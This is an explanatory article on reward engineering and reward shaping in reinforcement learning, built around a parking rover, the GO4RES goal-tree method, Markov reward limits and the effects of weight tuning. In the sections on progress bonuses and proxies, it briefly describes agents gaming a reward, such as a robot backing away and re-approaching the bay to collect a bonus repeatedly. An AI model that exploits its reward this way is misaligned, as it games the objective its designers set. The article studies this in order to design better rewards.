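# Reward engineering and reward shaping: defining and tuning the objective of a search or reinforcement learning system

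## What do reward engineering and reward shaping mean?

Reward engineering means turning what a designer wants from a learning or searching system into a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Reward shaping has two main senses. One is tuning the numbers in that formula afterwards. The older sense, which most reinforcement learning papers use, is giving the system extra rewards so that it learns faster.

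### Agents, returns and fitness

In reinforcement learning, the learner is an *agent*, a program that acts in an *environment*. For example, the agent might control a small robot that has to park in a marked bay. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (its position, heading and sensor readings), and the agent picks an *action*, such as steering left or reversing a few centimetres. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

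More exactly, the agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets 1 on parking and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.95. Parking 20 steps from now is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and parking 40 steps from now is worth about 0.13. The quicker policy therefore has the higher return, even though the designer wrote nothing about speed.

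A reward of this kind is *sparse*: the agent receives it rarely, in this case only on success. A robot that starts by moving at random may need a great many attempts before it blunders into the bay. When it does, it still faces what Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes as perhaps the biggest challenge in the field, the temporal credit assignment problem. The agent has to work out how much each of its many decisions contributed to the total. A *dense* reward gives feedback at most steps, which makes that easier. One for the parking robot might be

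R = −(1 × d + 1 × a + 3 × p)

where d is the distance to the centre of the bay and a is the angle between the robot and the painted lines, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The last term, p, is 1 if the robot's lidar (a laser rangefinder) detects anything nearer than 50 cm, and 0 otherwise. Each of d, a and p is a *reward term*, and the numbers 1, 1 and 3 are the *weights*. With d at 0.5, a at 0.2 and nothing close by, the reward is −0.7. If the robot creeps forward until d is 0.4 but comes too near a post, the reward drops to −3.6. The formula is a cut-down relative of the one that Chan, Zilberman and Cheng (2026), in *GO4RES*, construct for a parking rover, where avoiding collisions also carries a weight of 3.

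Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, selects the best and varies them to produce the next generation. If the task is to park a robot, each candidate could be a complete set of steering rules. The *fitness function* would score a whole attempt at parking, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives a number at every step. Chan and colleagues use "reward function" for both, and list objective function, fitness function, cost function, value function and reward signal as names for the same thing in different disciplines. Two of these names can confuse newcomers. In reinforcement learning, a value function normally means an estimate of future reward, not the reward itself. An "objective function" is a formula, while the objective itself is usually stated in ordinary language.

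### What the designer wants and what the formula scores

For the robot, the *objective* might be "park safely in an open bay". The *task metric*, which the designer uses to judge the finished robot, might be the share of a hundred attempts that end inside the lines without contact. The *reward function* is the formula R above, and it is the only one of the three that the learning algorithm optimizes.

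Designers who don't train directly on the task metric usually avoid it because it is sparse. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward function matching the true metric exactly, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is often hard to learn from. In practice, experts replace it with a dense function that they find by trial and error. The objective is therefore translated twice, first into a metric and then into a reward, and either step can lose part of it.

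Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, gave the second translation a mathematical form. They call it the optimal reward problem, and it contains two reward functions. R_O expresses the designer's own goals. R(·, θ) is the function from which the agent learns, with adjustable parameters θ. The designer's problem is to find

θ* = the θ that maximises the long-run average of R_O when the agent learns from R(·, θ).

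The two functions can differ. An agent with limited time or memory may score higher on R_O if it learns from another function, and this possibility justifies dense rewards. In the parking example, R_O is 1 for a clean park, and θ could be the three weights and the 50 cm limit.

The objective is harder to determine than R_O, because a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as only an observation about what the designer wants, which a system should interpret in the context where the designer wrote it. For example, the angle term a makes sense in a lot with painted lines but measures nothing on gravel, where the designer still wants the robot parked straight.

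### Defining, then tuning

Chan and colleagues define reward engineering as developing a reward function to guide a computational search, and reward shaping as the subsequent experimental fine-tuning of the "specific parameters and weights" associated with that function. By these definitions, deciding to include distance, angle and nearness in the parking reward, and how to measure each one, is engineering. Running the robot, finding that it brushes against posts, and raising the weight on p from 3 to 5 is shaping.

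Chan and colleagues do not keep to this order throughout the paper. When they present their own method, which builds the formula from a tree of goals and subgoals, they describe shaping as a fine-tuning process that works "as part of reward engineering". In their background section, they likewise say that developers doing reward engineering define *and tune* the function by trial and error. These passages can fit the order if "reward engineering" means both the whole job and its first stage, but that leaves it unclear whether a developer who changes a weight is still doing reward engineering.

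### The older meaning of shaping

The term "shaping" came from animal training. In the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments on operant conditioning, it meant rewarding successive approximations of a target behaviour, according to Lumen Learning's psychology text *Reinforcement*. Laud's example is an animal that has to learn to press a lever for food. Feeding the animal when it merely approaches the lever is faster than waiting for it to press the lever by accident.

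The idea carried over directly from animals to machines. Laud starts from a task with a *native* reward R and adds a shaping function F, which scores every transition from one state to the next. The agent then learns from R + F as if that were the reward of a separate problem. A 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm on learning to ride a bicycle by reinforcement learning already had "shaping" in its title. The analogy with animals is a little loose, because a trainer stops rewarding early approximations as the animal gets closer to the target behavior, whereas a fixed F keeps rewarding them throughout training.

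The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) gives a nearly standard definition of reward shaping as a technique in which "supplemental rewards are provided to make a problem easier to learn". This definition assumes that most problems have an obvious natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, to which the designer adds rewards for progress.

That presupposition explains much of the difference between the two usages. Wiewiora and Laud begin with an existing reward, so "adding to it" has a plain meaning, whereas Chan and colleagues begin with a sentence in English and no reward. If the parking robot's native reward is 1 for a clean park, then the distance and angle terms are there to help the agent learn, which makes them shaping rewards in Wiewiora's sense. Chan and colleagues would count choosing those same terms as engineering. Wiewiora's entry describes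 reward shaping as a method for "engineering a reward function", so the two terms overlapped before anyone treated them as separate steps.

Writers who accept the older sense still disagree about whether shaping may alter the task. For Laud, *successful* shaping makes the problem easier while preserving the best policy, which implies that shaping can also fail. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents at once, defines shaping much more broadly, as adding a term to the original reward or replacing it altogether, so almost any edit to a reward function counts. This definition allows for the possibility that the learned policy may change as a result.

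### Engineering as the wider word, and "reward design"

The term "reward engineering" has a shorter and patchier history. An early use is in Dewey's *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014). Dewey's principle is that as systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. It covers the whole problem of getting a reward right, without dividing it into steps. Arbital's *Reward engineering* borrows the phrase from Dewey for a more specific line of research, which replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy. In its examples, other machine learning systems define the proxy. For instance, one network learns to produce realistic samples by fooling a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. This narrower definition does not readily describe work such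 as adjusting the weight on a robot's collision penalty.

The most complete attempt to organize these terms is a survey by Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*. They searched for "reward shaping", "reward engineering" and "reward design" together, which suggests the phrases had become somewhat interchangeable, and ended up with 55 papers. Their introduction uses reward design as the general term for both reward engineering, which creates the reward function, and reward shaping, which is then used to "fine-tune and enhance" it.

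This division has the same order as Chan and colleagues', but its second step is a different operation. Ibrahim and colleagues' example of an engineered reward is a grid in which the agent gets +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Their example of shaping keeps both numbers and adds another reward, in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the +10 to +20 after a disappointing run would be shaping for Chan and colleagues, but in the survey's introduction it would presumably count as going back to the first step.

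Two sections later, the survey defines the terms differently. It calls reward shaping "the most common name for reward engineering, shaping or design methods" and then repeats Wiewiora's definition word for word, which Ibrahim and colleagues credit to Dewey. It calls reward engineering the "broader set of techniques", which includes designing a reward function from scratch and using other algorithms to design one. So engineering is the stage before shaping in one part of the survey and the category that contains shaping in another, much as in Chan and colleagues' paper. At least one university course uses the second arrangement. In the course slides *Reward Engineering*, Hahsler lists potential-based rewards, milestone bonuses and curiosity bonuses under "reward shaping techniques", along with methods that infer the whole reward from an expert's demonstrations.

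Other authors avoid the problem by calling everything "reward design", as Booth and colleagues do and Sorg, Singh and Lewis did. The textbook chapter *Rewards*, published by O'Reilly, uses the phrase for choices about a reward's scale, magnitude, frequency and potential for exploitation. Chan and colleagues would tune the scale, while the frequency depends heavily on which terms the function contains. "Reward design" is probably the safest phrase for the whole job, though it leaves both halves without names of their own.

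From here on, "reward shaping" on its own means tuning weights and parameters, as Chan and colleagues use the term, and "shaping reward" means an added reward in the older sense.

### Five edits to one reward

Suppose the parking robot has trained on the formula R and its designer is unhappy with the result. The table classifies five edits the designer could make. The second column follows Chan and colleagues' definitions, the third follows Wiewiora and Laud, and the fourth follows the broader definition in Ibrahim and colleagues' survey.

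| Edit to the parking reward | Define, then tune | Shaping as added reward | Engineering as the broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| New term: a charge for every second that passes | Engineering | Shaping if the charge is only an aid to learning; otherwise a change of task | Engineering |
| New sensor: radar in place of lidar for measuring p | Engineering | No name | Engineering |
| New weight: 5 in place of 3 on p | Shaping | No name, unless p is itself a shaping reward | Engineering |
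| New threshold: 20 cm in place of 50 cm for p | Shaping | No name, unless p is itself a shaping reward | Engineering |
| Bonus for progress: +0.1 for every step that brings the robot nearer the bay | Engineering | Shaping | Engineering, and within it shaping |

The change of weight is the easiest edit to place in the second column, but even there a new weight can be hard to distinguish from a new term. If the designer had included the time charge from the start with a weight of 0, switching it on would be a change of weight, and the robot would learn from the same formula as if the term had been added later. Chan and colleagues suggest the reverse for another reward function, setting a weight to 0 when a term no longer matters. The sensor edit is hard to classify for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues also use weights to express how much a developer trusts a sensor, as when fog degrades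 the lidar, so relying less on the lidar counts as shaping and removing it as engineering.

A threshold is a parameter, so it falls under shaping in the second column. But some thresholds do more than adjust a balance. The 50 cm limit, for example, defines "too close." If the designer lowers it to 20 cm because the lot is crowded and that distance is safe enough, they are making a decision about the objective, even if the change is called shaping.

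The progress bonus is the hardest case to classify. It is the textbook example of reward shaping in the older sense, but Chan and colleagues' definition makes it engineering because it is a new term. Its classification within the older sense also depends on details. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts a bonus that the agent can collect once, at a milestone, with one it can collect at every step. A one-time bonus cannot accumulate, although it may still change which routes the agent prefers. A repeated bonus can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish. The parking robot could earn its +0.1 many times by backing away from the bay and approaching again, since the edit adds no extra penalty for backing away. If the bonus is large enough to outweigh the distance penalty, parking late earns more reward than parking promptly. A designer who added the bonus purely to speed up learning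 would call it shaping, as would *ARMS*. It would not qualify under the definition in Ibrahim and colleagues' introduction, which requires that shaping not alter the best policy.

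## How is an objective turned into a reward function?

To turn an objective such as "park the rover" into a formula, a designer has to split it into subgoals, find something measurable for each, put the measurements on a common scale, decide how to combine them, and write out the result. Chan and colleagues work through these steps for a small autonomous rover. Their method, GO4RES, comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system should do before anyone builds it. The designer draws a tree of goals, attaches measurements and weights to it, and compiles it into a reward function.

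### Splitting the objective into subgoals

The goal at the top of the rover's tree is to park autonomously. Chan and colleagues split it into four subgoals and split two of those again, stopping once a sensor can measure a goal.

| Subgoal and its weight | What the rover should do | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Park in an open spot (1) | Line up with the markings | Angle to the painted lines, from a side camera |
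| | Stop in the centre of the spot | Distance to the target coordinates, from GPS |
| Avoid collisions (3) | Keep away from objects all round | Distance to the nearest object, from lidar |
| | Keep away from objects in front | Distance to the nearest object, from radar |
| | Hit nothing | Pressure on the bumper |
| Finish as soon as possible (1) | Park quickly | Time since the start |
| Find a spot with room for disabled parking (0.5) | Choose a spot with few neighbours | Number of vehicles near the spot, from lidar |

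The notation is a variation on KAOS, an established way of modelling goals. According to van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), designers can extend such a tree down by asking how the system could meet a goal, which gives them subgoals, or up by asking why anyone wants the goal, which gives them a more general one.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) relies mainly on the second question. The designer lists every objective that comes to mind, asks why each one matters, and repeats this until only *fundamental* objectives, which matter for their own sake, remain. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to "minimise time". Shi and Knox want to reward outcomes because extra terms for intermediate behaviour tend to encode the designer's ideas about how to do the task.

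The rover's tree is less strict. Keeping away from objects is a means of not hitting them, yet Chan and colleagues place it beside "hit nothing" and give the two equal weight. The practical reason is that a bumper gives no reading until the rover hits something, while a distance sensor gives feedback as the rover approaches. The drawback is that the rover is penalized for being near parked cars even when it parks perfectly between them.

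Neither question guarantees a complete list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, then to tick those relevant to them on a master list of 28. The 62 students who properly completed the first study ticked 13.6 objectives on average but had written down only 6.0 of these unaided, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. They had already chosen a business school in real life, so unfamiliarity with the decision is a poor explanation for the omissions.

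Published driving rewards can also leave out relevant goals, although a designer can add a missing goal after watching the system misbehave. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found nine publications that omitted passenger comfort, and they say the rewards they examined consistently overlook economic matters such as fuel. Some of these omissions may be deliberate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends including only the necessary terms, because too many make tuning harder and can give the agent conflicting signals. For parking, the survey identifies final position and heading as the focus, which are the two goals under "park in an open spot".

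### Finding something to measure

In GO4RES, each goal at the bottom of the tree gets a *utility function*, code that turns sensor readings into a number. Decision analysts have studied how to choose such measures for longer than reward designers have. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes three kinds: natural measures, such as seconds for time; proxies, which track something related to the objective; and scales constructed for the purpose. Keeney and Gregory consider a measure good if it is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

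Elapsed time does well on all five. The count of vehicles near the target spot does worse because it measures room only indirectly. One van parked over the line can leave less space for a wheelchair than two small cars parked properly, yet the van scores better because it is only one vehicle.

Abouelazm and colleagues' review shows how much can depend on the measure even when designers agree on the goal. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which treats a bump at walking pace like hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative makes the penalty depend on the vehicle's speed v at impact:

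safety reward = −x × (v² + 0.5)

where x is a constant that the designer picks. If v is in metres per second, a collision at 10 m/s costs about 22 times as much as one at 2 m/s. Neither version distinguishes a near miss from a safe drive, so other designers use a continuous measure of risk. Abouelazm and colleagues report that time to collision suits this better than distance, because a short distance is not necessarily dangerous. The rover's tree uses distance, so it scores a rover standing still 10 cm from a wall the same as one rolling towards the wall at that moment.

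Measures of progress can also be misleading. An agent rewarded for speed or distance travelled can collect that reward while driving away from its destination. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal fixes this, but Abouelazm and colleagues prefer distance along the road because the route is seldom straight. The rover's GPS term also uses straight-line distance, so when the rover is on the far side of a row of parked cars, it may be close to its spot by this measure and still have a long way to drive.

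### Bringing the measurements to a common scale

If parking takes 60 seconds and ends half a metre off centre, adding 60 to 0.5 makes the half metre almost irrelevant. GO4RES therefore requires every utility function to return a value between 0 and 1. One common way to do this is

u = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where x is the raw reading and the designer decides what counts as lowest and highest.

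Those limits affect how much each term counts. Suppose the designer takes 60 seconds as the longest plausible parking time. Each second then adds 1/60 to the time term. With a limit of 600 seconds, it adds 1/600, which has the same effect as cutting the weight on time to a tenth. A tight limit causes a different problem if the designer caps u at 1, because the rover is then not penalized for any delay beyond 60 seconds. Chan and colleagues give no limits for the rover's sensors, so the weights in their tree do not fully determine how the rover should trade seconds against centimetres.

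The recipe also appears in *RDA* (2026), an automated reward design system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. Its prompt instructs the model to bring each component into the range 0 to 1, multiply it by an explicit weight and add up the results.

When scaling measurements, the designer must also decide whether higher or lower values are better. GO4RES minimises by default, so its formula is a cost function and lower scores are better. Angle, elapsed time and bumper pressure already fit this convention. For goals where higher readings are better, such as distance to an obstacle, GO4RES uses 1 minus the reading.

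### Choosing how the terms combine

In KAOS, meeting all the subgoals of an AND refinement is enough to meet the parent goal, as is meeting any one alternative of an OR refinement. GO4RES replaces these logical rules with arithmetic. It computes AND as a weighted average of the subgoals' values, and OR as either the minimum or the maximum of the weighted values, whichever the designer specifies on the branch.

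For the average at the top of the tree, GO4RES divides each weight by their total. The rover's weights are 1, 3, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 5.5, so the normalised weights are 0.182, 0.545, 0.182 and 0.091. The program then visits every branch from the bottom up and assembles the cost:

C = 0.182 × (a + d)/2 + 0.545 × (n + b)/2 + 0.182 × t + 0.091 × v

n = min(0.3 × (1 − lidar), 1 × (1 − radar))

Here a is the angle to the lines, d the distance to the centre of the spot, b the bumper pressure, t the elapsed time and v the number of vehicles near the spot, all between 0 and 1. The term n, which covers nearness to obstacles, is the tree's only OR refinement. The weight of 0.3 means the lidar is the less trusted sensor, as it might be in fog.

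Unlike a logical AND, an average lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. A rover that stops exactly in the centre but crooked, with a at 0.4 and d at 0, scores the same as one that is slightly crooked and slightly off-centre, with a and d both at 0.2. If the designer would reject the first rover outright, the average does not reflect that.

Weighted sums are still popular. Shi and Knox point out that a sum is easy to interpret and compute with, and that a designer can still build curves and thresholds into the individual terms. Most of the driving publications that Abouelazm and colleagues review just add up the reward terms, which gives safety no explicit priority over progress. A *lexicographic* ordering instead ranks the objectives and considers them one at a time, so if safety ranks above comfort, more comfort can never make up for a loss of safety. This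 removes the weights, but the designer has to set a threshold for each objective by hand, and no two objectives can be equally important.

### What happens when the rover's sensors disagree

The sensor readings below are invented to test Chan and colleagues' formula, which they do not evaluate on any readings. The arithmetic is also not from their paper.

For example, a rover partway through parking might have a = 0.2, d = 0.5, b = 0, t = 0.3 and v = 0.5. Both distance sensors read 0.5, so the nearest object is a medium distance away. The lidar part of n is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the radar part is 0.5. The minimum is 0.15, which makes C about 0.205.

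Now suppose a post is right in front of the rover, but fog hides it from the lidar. The radar reads 0.05 and the lidar reads 0.9. The lidar part falls to 0.03, the radar part rises to 0.95, and n is 0.03. The total cost C drops to about 0.172. Because the rover is supposed to minimise C, it does better on these readings by nearly touching the post.

Chan and colleagues chose the minimum because they wanted the rover to keep its distance from the nearest object that either sensor detects. But the formula takes the minimum of the distances' complements, which shrink as the distances grow, so leaving the weights aside, it selects the farthest object instead.

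The weights add a second problem. In the first case both sensors gave the same reading, but the lidar, which the designer trusts less, determined the result, because its weight of 0.3 makes its part smaller and the minimum is the smaller part. The radar affects n only when its reading is above 0.7 + 0.3 × lidar, so a radar reading below 0.7 never has any effect. If the lidar failed and the designer set its weight to 0, n would always be 0 and the radar would stop counting as well. In a plain weighted sum, a smaller weight makes a term count for less.

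The 0.3 also caps the nearness term's contribution to C at 0.082, less than half of what elapsed time can add, even though avoiding collisions has the largest weight in the tree.

Changing MIN to MAX fixes both faults. With the hidden post, n becomes 0.95. When both sensors read 0.5, the radar determines the result, as the designer intended. Taking the minimum before the complement, as 1 − min(0.3 × lidar, radar), fixes only the first fault. The post again gives 0.95, but the lidar still determines the result when both sensors read 0.5.

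The mistake may have started higher in the goal hierarchy, when the designer chose an OR refinement. Safety requires the way to be clear according to *both* sensors, which is closer to an AND. Taking the smaller of two costs is a reasonable translation of OR, because the parent goal is then satisfied as well as its better-satisfied subgoal.

### What GO4RES has demonstrated

Chan and colleagues give two demonstrations. One is the rover's tree and the formula compiled from it. In the other, they take an existing reward function for evolving a spacecraft antenna, rebuild it as a goal tree and recover the same expression. According to a caption, the rover was trained with its formula, but they report no training results, such as a success rate, a learning curve or a comparison with a hand-written reward. They also don't test whether developers make fewer mistakes with a tree than with code.

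They acknowledge that an experienced developer might arrive at the same formula without a tree, and that a domain expert still has to identify the top-level goals, consider how those goals trade off, break them down and set the weights. They leave the formal rules for combining goals to a later paper, and the rover's nearness term shows why those rules are needed.

The tree lets a reader trace each piece of the formula back to the goal it serves. This makes the nearness fault easy to locate and repair, since the whole problem lies in one label on one branch. The tree did not prevent the fault, though, because "Rover maximizes distance to surrounding objects" is a sensible goal in English, and the fault shows only when someone calculates values with the compiled formula.

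### Objectives that resist measurement

Every branch of the rover's tree ends at a sensor, but many objectives are never broken down into something a sensor can measure. Van Lamsweerde calls a goal *soft* if nobody can clearly establish whether the system has met it, and requirements engineers settle for meeting such goals within acceptable limits.

Passenger comfort is one example. The industry standard that Abouelazm and colleagues discuss defines comfort by the vibrations that reach a passenger's spine, and the result varies with the person's age and height and the length of the journey. This is impractical for a car whose passengers keep changing, so designers penalise hard acceleration or sharp steering instead. None of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues review covers the fuller definition of comfort they recommend.

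Shi and Knox offer remedies for several versions of this problem. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer can break it into more concrete parts. If a proxy can't be observed during training, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If an agent could game a proxy, the designer can use several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the intended behaviour. If no set of measures captures an objective, they suggest redefining it. That may be the only practical option, but the objective then depends partly on which sensors are available. Shi and Knox present no experiments, so how often these remedies work is an open question.

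Some things are easy to detect but hard to value. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". The rover's formula has to assign such values because it combines all its terms into one number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single number can encode only goals that are comparable and share a common measure. A designer who thinks that no amount of saved time could make up for an injury cannot express that with a finite weight.

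### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even if the designer knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable and can measure everything, there may be no suitable reward function of the usual kind. The usual kind is a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions). They proved that, under each definition, some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward function that works.

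Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one of the states. The agent could be a cleaning robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and can either vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, and does not mind which is which.

Let the rewards for vacuuming and mopping be x₁ and x₂ in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ in the second. With the discount factor γ, one round of the acceptable policies is worth

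x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁

and one round of the unacceptable ones, which do the same thing in both rooms, is worth

x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂.

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of numbers can achieve this. The robot repeats the same round indefinitely, so the same is true of the returns. The value of mopping in this example depends on what the robot does in the other room, which a Markov reward cannot include.

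Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random sets of policies are probably a poor guide to the tasks people want, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a designer will meet the problem.

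Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It turns the task into a set of linear inequalities and solves them in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the input. But the designer has to supply a complete model of the environment and spell out the task as policies or trajectories, and few people building a parking rover could do either. The paper also shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, so a reward that works in one environment may fail in another.

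Later work has looked for the exact limits of what a reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) addresses the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises the answer: a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences over policies exactly when the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition about time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three kinds of task that designers might want: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent *could* do as well as what it does.

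If the cleaning robot's state includes what it did in the last room, the designer can reward it for doing the other job next. *Reward machines* add this kind of memory systematically. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, they are small automata that track just enough history to make the reward Markov again, so that ordinary learning algorithms still work. In one of its examples, a mining agent receives a reward of 1 if it collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum.

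Even in a parking task, the reward can depend on events that the final state doesn't record. Suppose the designer wants to give the rover a reward of 1 for finishing inside the lines without having touched anything. When the rover stops, its position and sensor readings may not show that it scraped a car on the way in. The designer can end the attempt at the first contact, or add a yes-or-no record of contact to the state.

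## What does changing the weights do?

Changing a weight can change which behaviour earns the most reward. It can also change whether the agent learns that behaviour. A designer who looks only at the trained agent can't easily tell which has happened.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, write a reward function with adjustable weights as

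R = α(r + f_w)

where r is the task's original reward, f_w is an added reward with weights w, and α is a positive number that scales the whole sum. They call adding f_w "reward shaping", but tuning w and α while the terms stay the same is also shaping in Chan and colleagues' sense.

One of their tasks is LunarLander, a standard test problem in which a simulated probe has to land on a platform. Its reward function is

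R = α(landing + w₁ × approach + w₂ × contact − w₃ × speed − w₄ × tilt − fuel)

The landing term is the sparse original reward, positive for a safe landing and negative for a crash. The other terms give the probe feedback during the descent. Dierkes and colleagues tune the four weights but keep the fuel penalty fixed, because they treat it as a physical fact about the probe.

Tuning the weights takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent on R from start to finish. The outer loop scores the trained policy by the task metric, which for LunarLander is landing time, then picks new weights and starts another training run. This is the optimal reward problem of Sorg, Singh and Lewis, with the weights as θ. The inner loop doesn't use the task metric, so the metric can be as sparse as the designer likes.

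*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls running the outer loop by hand a "semi-blind manual process". The designer stops at the first acceptable policy and never learns how much better another set of weights would have been. Its example is a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. One team trained the controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team compared several ways of combining speed and smoothness, and some of its policies were better than the originals.

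It is also hard to predict results from the weights. Doubling the weight on a power station's output won't necessarily double the output, because the relationship between weights and outcomes may not be linear.

### Why behaviour can jump

Suppose a delivery robot can learn only three policies. Policy A averages 4 km/h with no collisions, B averages 6 km/h with 1.5 collisions a week, and C averages 10 km/h with 3 collisions a week. The reward is speed minus w times collisions.

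| Weight w | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 7 | C |
| 1.9 | 4 | 3.15 | 4.3 | C |
| 2.1 | 4 | 2.85 | 3.7 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | A |

C beats A when 10 − 3w is more than 4, so when w is below 2. Raising w from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore takes the robot from 10 km/h and three collisions a week to 4 km/h and none, but raising it further, even to 200, changes nothing. A designer who tried w = 1 and then w = 1.5 would also see no change and might conclude that the weight hardly matters.

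As w goes from 1.9 to 2.1, the best available score falls gradually from 4.3 to 4, while the policy that achieves it switches. Xu (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*. If two reward functions never differ by more than ε at any step, their optimal values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.95, changing the reward by 0.01 can move the optimal value by at most 0.2. No such limit applies to the optimal policy, which can change abruptly wherever two actions are tied or nearly tied for best.

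Real tasks offer far more than three policies, so the jumps may be smaller and more frequent. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that in a task with finitely many states and actions, neighbouring best policies almost always differ in what the agent does in only one state. That can still be a big change if the state is the junction where the robot chooses between a quiet street and a busy one.

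Xu also proves that *entropy regularisation*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices partly random, makes the policy change gradually as the weights change. As a simplified illustration, suppose the robot picks each of the three policies with a probability proportional to exp(score/0.5). It then picks C 61% of the time at w = 1.9 and 33% of the time at w = 2.1. But even at w = 1.9, the robot follows an inferior policy about 40% of the time.

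### The policy that no weight selects

B never wins in the table, and it would not win at any other value of w. The average of A's and C's scores is 7 − 1.5w, which is always 1 more than B's score of 6 − 1.5w. The higher of A's and C's scores is at least that average, so it always beats B's.

Yet B is faster than A and hits fewer things than C, so neither A nor C is plainly better than B. Li and colleagues say that one policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three of the robot's policies are on it, but a weighted sum can select only two of them.

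In general, a linear weighting cannot find solutions off the convex hull of the front, according to *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). On a graph of speed against safety, the hull is the shape a string would make if pulled tight around the points. B sits in a dent between A and C, so the string does not touch it.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, observed this in an experiment with a known front. A submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away, so it has to trade treasure against time. The front has ten solutions and curves inward. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 11 weightings of the two goals, for 400,000 steps each, and repeated the experiment ten times. The weighted sum ended up with only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. *Pareto Q-learning*,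 an algorithm that keeps many trade-offs in memory instead of using one set of weights, found nine. It needs a lot of memory, though, and they could not use it on their second, larger task.

*Chebyshev scalarisation*, a different way of combining the measures, can select B. It scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here 10 km/h with no collisions. With a weight of 1 on speed and 2 on collisions, the largest shortfall is 6 for A and C but 4 for B, so the method selects B. In Shah and Jeewa's submarine task, it found three solutions, only one more than the weighted sum, and on the larger task it found fewer.

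Non-linear rules also make learning harder. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the return being a sum of rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that this may not hold when rewards are combined non-linearly. For example, the largest shortfall over a week is not the sum of each day's largest shortfall.

### What mixing A and C would change

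If the robot may choose at random, B is no longer on the Pareto front. Suppose the robot tosses a coin every Monday and follows A or C for the week. On average it travels at 7 km/h and has 1.5 collisions a week, which is faster than B and equally safe.

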